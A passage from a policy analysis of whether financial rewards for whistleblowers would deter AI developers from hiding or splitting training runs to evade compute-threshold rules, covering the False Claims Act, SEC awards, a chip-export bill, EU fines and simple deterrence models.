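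The False Claims Act is more promising, because AI developers sell to the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers, which can reach three times its loss plus penalties. If a federal agency asked a developer for its model's training compute before signing a contract, and the developer gave the false figure of 5×10^25 operations, an engineer who knew the true figure might have a case. The engineer would have to show that the false figure mattered to the agency's decision to pay. The case would be much weaker if the developer had only made a general promise to obey the law. There is also some doubt about the future of these private lawsuits, since a federal judge in Florida held them unconstitutional in 2024. California has a similar law for claims on state money.

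Of these programs, the proposed one for chip exports is the most closely related to AI. Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, the Commerce Department would pay people who report illegal exports. The text the U.S. Senate (2026) considered in May sets no minimum fine and allows anonymous reports. The department would have to decide within 60 days whether a report was credible, and update the person who made it at least every 90 days. People who aren't US citizens could also claim payment, which would matter to the many AI staff on work visas.

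The bill covers only export controls, so it would not apply to a run split across four sites in the United States. It would apply if the company had illegally sent chips to a site abroad to hide part of the run. The engineers who connected that site might then be able to claim a reward for reporting the chips, and the investigation could reveal the rest of the run.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse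 in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Its supporters' reasoning also applies to split runs. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and that officials are reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about the violation. Shipping records show where a chip went, but usually only an insider can show what managers knew. Similarly, chip records could prove the size of a split run, but an email from a research lead would be better evidence of why the company split it.

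### Misleading investors

The most likely way to get paid is through the SEC, if the company told investors that it was complying with AI laws. The SEC would need to prove that the statement was false or misleading, made in connection with buying or selling securities, and material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Under the main fraud rule, it must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, but carelessness is enough under some of the rules on selling securities. Unlike a shareholder who sues, the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

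The size of European fines helps make a hidden run material. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of that, or €600 million, and might have to withdraw the model from Europe. Investors would want to know about that. They might not care about a $1 million penalty in California, unless the news would drive away customers or lead to a wider investigation.

Whether the company committed fraud depends on what it said as well as what it did. "We are committed to responsible AI" is probably too vague to count as fraud. "We have notified the European Commission of all our models above the threshold" would be a clear lie if the company had left one out. Staying silent may be lawful, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a pure omission does not violate the main rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth still can.

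In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges over a half-truth. The SEC said the company had told investors that its users' data might be misused when it already knew that it had been. A developer that warned of possible fines under the EU AI Act while hiding a run from the Commission would be in a similar position. The reward on a penalty of that size would be $10 million to $30 million.

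Fraud rules also apply when a private company sells shares, so an employee doesn't have to wait for a stock-market listing to report fraud. But a private company makes many of its promises in confidential documents that few engineers see. A listed company has to publish regular reports, certified by its chief executive and finance chief, which any employee can compare with what they know. When an AI company lists its shares, its staff also gain the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report suspected fraud.

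Listed companies rarely have reason to tell investors how much compute each model took, so most engineers would still be unable to spot a false figure. Someone in finance or legal would be more likely to notice that the company's statement about compliance didn't match what it was doing.

This route could especially help an engineer in California who wants to report a false notice to Brussels and would otherwise have little protection. The engineer could tell the SEC that the company had misled its investors, and tell the AI Office about the notice. But the SEC pays only for its own cases and for related ones brought by certain American authorities. If the European Commission fined the company €600 million and the SEC took no action, the engineer would receive no award.

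### What a reward would be worth to an engineer

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and offers no reward for reporting. If California paid 10% to 30% of the penalty, someone who reported a violation that drew the maximum would get $100,000 to $300,000. That is about two to six months' income for an Anthropic engineer earning the median of about $557,000 a year. A program that copied the SEC's rules exactly would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

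An engineer who cared only about money would report if

$$q \cdot s \cdot F > L$$

Here F is the penalty, s is the engineer's share, q is the chance that the report leads to a penalty that the state collects, and L is what the engineer expects to lose by reporting. Careers suffered in about half of Beri and Baker's cases, so suppose there is a 50% chance that reporting costs the engineer three years' pay. Then L is about $840,000, before counting any rise in the value of lost shares. If q and s are both 20%, the penalty would have to be about $21 million. Under SB 53, that would take 21 violations, each with the maximum penalty.

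Even the SEC's penalties are often too small for a reward to justify the risk of reporting. The SEC (2026) announced in November that it had obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026, including $343 million in civil penalties. It brought 235 cases, not counting follow-up proceedings. Spread evenly, the total would be $4.7 million per case, which would give a reward of $470,000 to $1.4 million. At a 20% chance of success, no engineer would take this risk for the money alone. By contrast, a 20% share of the Facebook penalty would be worth $4 million on average at the same chance of success.

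Whistleblowers get no share of a fine under the EU directive, which only allows governments to offer them financial help with legal proceedings. If they could claim 10% to 30% of a €600 million fine, they would receive €60 million to €180 million. Even the lower figure is more than the engineer would earn in a century at current pay.

### Do rewards lead to more reports?

Financial rewards seem to make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found this effect, which is partly why Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers. Experiments can isolate the effect of money, but their participants don't risk a career. Beri and Baker's own cases provide less evidence of the effect, since only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a process that could have paid them. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who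 reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Evidence from real companies is consistent with this. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so their employees can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Other differences between the industries could explain part of the gap.

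In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee tested whether the SEC's whistleblower program prevents fraud. Before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, some companies already faced a similar risk because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws let whistleblowers claim part of what the state recovered. Berger and Lee compared these companies with those that first faced the risk under Dodd-Frank. After the law passed, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Congress introduced new whistleblower protections at the same time, so the reward may not explain the whole drop.

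In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied False Claims Act cases about Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. He compared spending on the kinds of care involved in several large lawsuits with spending on similar care. By that measure, settlements of $1.9 billion saved nearly $19 billion over five years by deterring improper billing, about ten times the money recovered.

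These results probably overstate how well a reward would deter violations of compute rules. When a hospital overbills Medicare, the government loses a measurable sum and has every reason to recover it. A false compute figure may cause no financial loss, so the penalty depends on what lawmakers wrote into the statute. Berger and Lee's more modest figure also implies that most fraud continued.

### When evasion stops paying

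A company that thinks only about money will avoid splitting a run if

$$c \cdot L > G$$

Here c is the chance that someone exposes the run and the authorities punish the company, L is now the company's total loss if that happens, and G is what it gains by hiding the run. The earlier estimate was that a group of 50 people has a 5% to 20% chance of exposing the run within a year. That range is generous for c, because some reports will not lead to punishment.

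The gain is harder to estimate. If the company only avoids some testing and paperwork, the gain might be €10 million. If hiding the run lets the company release a model three months earlier, and the model earns €1 billion a year in profit, the gain is €250 million. The table treats a dollar and a euro as equal. Its last row adds €1 billion in lost sales, assuming the Commission makes the company withdraw the model.

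| Total loss if punished | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 20% | Chance needed to outweigh €10 million | Chance needed to outweigh €250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five maximum SB 53 penalties: €5 million | €0.25 million | €1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| Maximum EU fine: €600 million | €30 million | €120 million | 1.7% | 42% |
| EU fine and lost sales: €1.6 billion | €80 million | €320 million | 0.6% | 16% |

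California's penalties alone would not deter the company in any of these cases, even if it were certain to pay them. The maximum EU fine would deter it from hiding a run just to avoid paperwork. The fine would not deter a company that expected to gain €250 million, unless exposure were much more likely than the earlier estimate suggests. With the lost sales included, whether the company would be deterred depends on where in the 5% to 20% range the true chance of exposure lies.

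The calculation leaves out some losses that might matter more than the fines. Business customers could leave, and a safety-minded research team might resign. With a 20% chance of exposure, all the losses together would have to exceed €1.25 billion to outweigh a gain of €250 million. A large developer could lose that much, particularly if the scandal led to stricter laws. But as far as is publicly known, the Commission has never fined anyone over a compute figure, and its first fine might be far below the maximum.

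Executives may also weigh their own interests differently from the company's. Shareholders pay most of a corporate fine, while the executive who hid the run may already have collected a bonus for the model. But executives can be personally liable under securities law, and in fiscal year 2026 two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases included charges against at least one individual. An executive deciding whether to sign a false statement to investors may fear personal charges more than a fine on the company.

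### A larger penalty or a reward?

California would have to raise its penalties before rewards for reporting could deter the company. A reward can make exposure more likely, but even if exposure were certain, five maximum penalties would total less than the company's gain. If a company gains $10 million and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalties would have to total $50 million to deter it. A small reward might still produce useful reports, which could alert the state to a dangerous model, but the company would have little financial reason to change its plans.

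In Europe, where the fine is already large, a reward could add a lot to deterrence. Suppose a reward tripled each person's chance of reporting, roughly the difference between healthcare and other industries in the study by Dyck and colleagues. For a group of 50, the chance of exposure would rise from 5% to 14% at the lower end of the range, and from 20% to 49% at the upper end. The expected fine would rise from €30 million to €84 million at the lower end, and from €120 million to €290 million at the upper end, which would exceed the €250 million gain.

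Tripling the fine instead would do slightly better at the upper end, bringing the expected loss to €360 million, because the chance of exposure can't keep rising in proportion once it is high. A larger fine would also increase the reward if the reward is a percentage of the fine. But €600 million is already more than all the civil penalties the SEC obtained in a year, and it may be easier to persuade lawmakers to share an existing fine than to triple it.

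A reward would also raise the amount the company would have to pay employees to stay quiet. If an engineer had a 20% chance of earning at least €60 million by reporting, that chance would be worth €12 million on average. To match that for all 53 people who know the layout or the purpose, the company would have to promise them €636 million in total, far more than the run is worth. The regulator needs only one of them to report. If the company kept the group down to 18, the cost would be €216 million, just below its gain from the run. Real employees care less about money than this calculation assumes, and only the first to report could expect the full reward. A large reward would also push companies to keep the group small, which Baker and colleagues already see as a weakness of relying on employees.

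Beri and Baker cite the economist Yehonatan Givati, who calculated that the best reward rises with the gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both are high in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying more than 10% to 30%, unless the fines are large enough to make up for a lower percentage. The reward should always be smaller than the fine, because otherwise the company and the whistleblower could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

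### False tips and moral motives

Rewards attract people with weak or invented claims. The SEC permanently barred five people from its program in 2025 for repeated frivolous claims, and still had to deal with the 12,000 tips from two individuals. The Senate's chip bill would let officials block people who keep sending reports that aren't credible, and would pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. A small office would need similar rules. The three people who receive reports at the EU's AI Office could not read thousands of tips a month carefully.

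False tips weaken deterrence only if they succeed. If a company that obeys the rules has a chance f of being punished anyway, it saves less by obeying, and the condition becomes

$$(c - f) \cdot L > G$$

In the European example, suppose a reward raised c to 14% but also led the Commission to punish innocent companies 5% of the time. The part of the expected fine that deters violations would fall from €84 million to €54 million. A 5% error rate seems much higher than compute rules would produce, because an innocent company can show how many chips it used and for how long. Claims that a model was dangerous or that managers had ignored a risk would be harder to disprove, so it might make sense for a reward program to start with missing notices and false compute figures.

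People might also wait to report until the penalty had grown. This would be a particular problem with a 90-day run, because an engineer could let the company finish training and release the model before claiming a share of a larger fine. It helps that the SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay and requires information to be original, since anyone who waits risks a colleague reporting first.

The other common worry is that payment weakens people's moral reasons for speaking. Beri and Baker report that Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence on this. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and stood to receive 15% to 25% of the proceeds, but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. The whistleblowers had an obvious reason to say so, but the reward hadn't stopped them from coming forward.

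Employees may have less moral motivation to report a split run, so payment would have less of it to weaken. A reward might persuade an engineer who sees little harm in a false compute figure, while a safety researcher who thinks the model is dangerous may care more about protection and a regulator who listens. If payment does weaken moral motives, a small reward is the worst choice, because it could put off the researcher without being large enough to persuade the engineer. California's current penalties could fund only small rewards.

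Beri and Baker also warn against introducing very large fines and rewards all at once. AI companies might then resist other rules, for example by arguing that a generous whistleblower program makes audits unnecessary. Beri and Baker suggest that governments could instead start with a few laws and add more over time.
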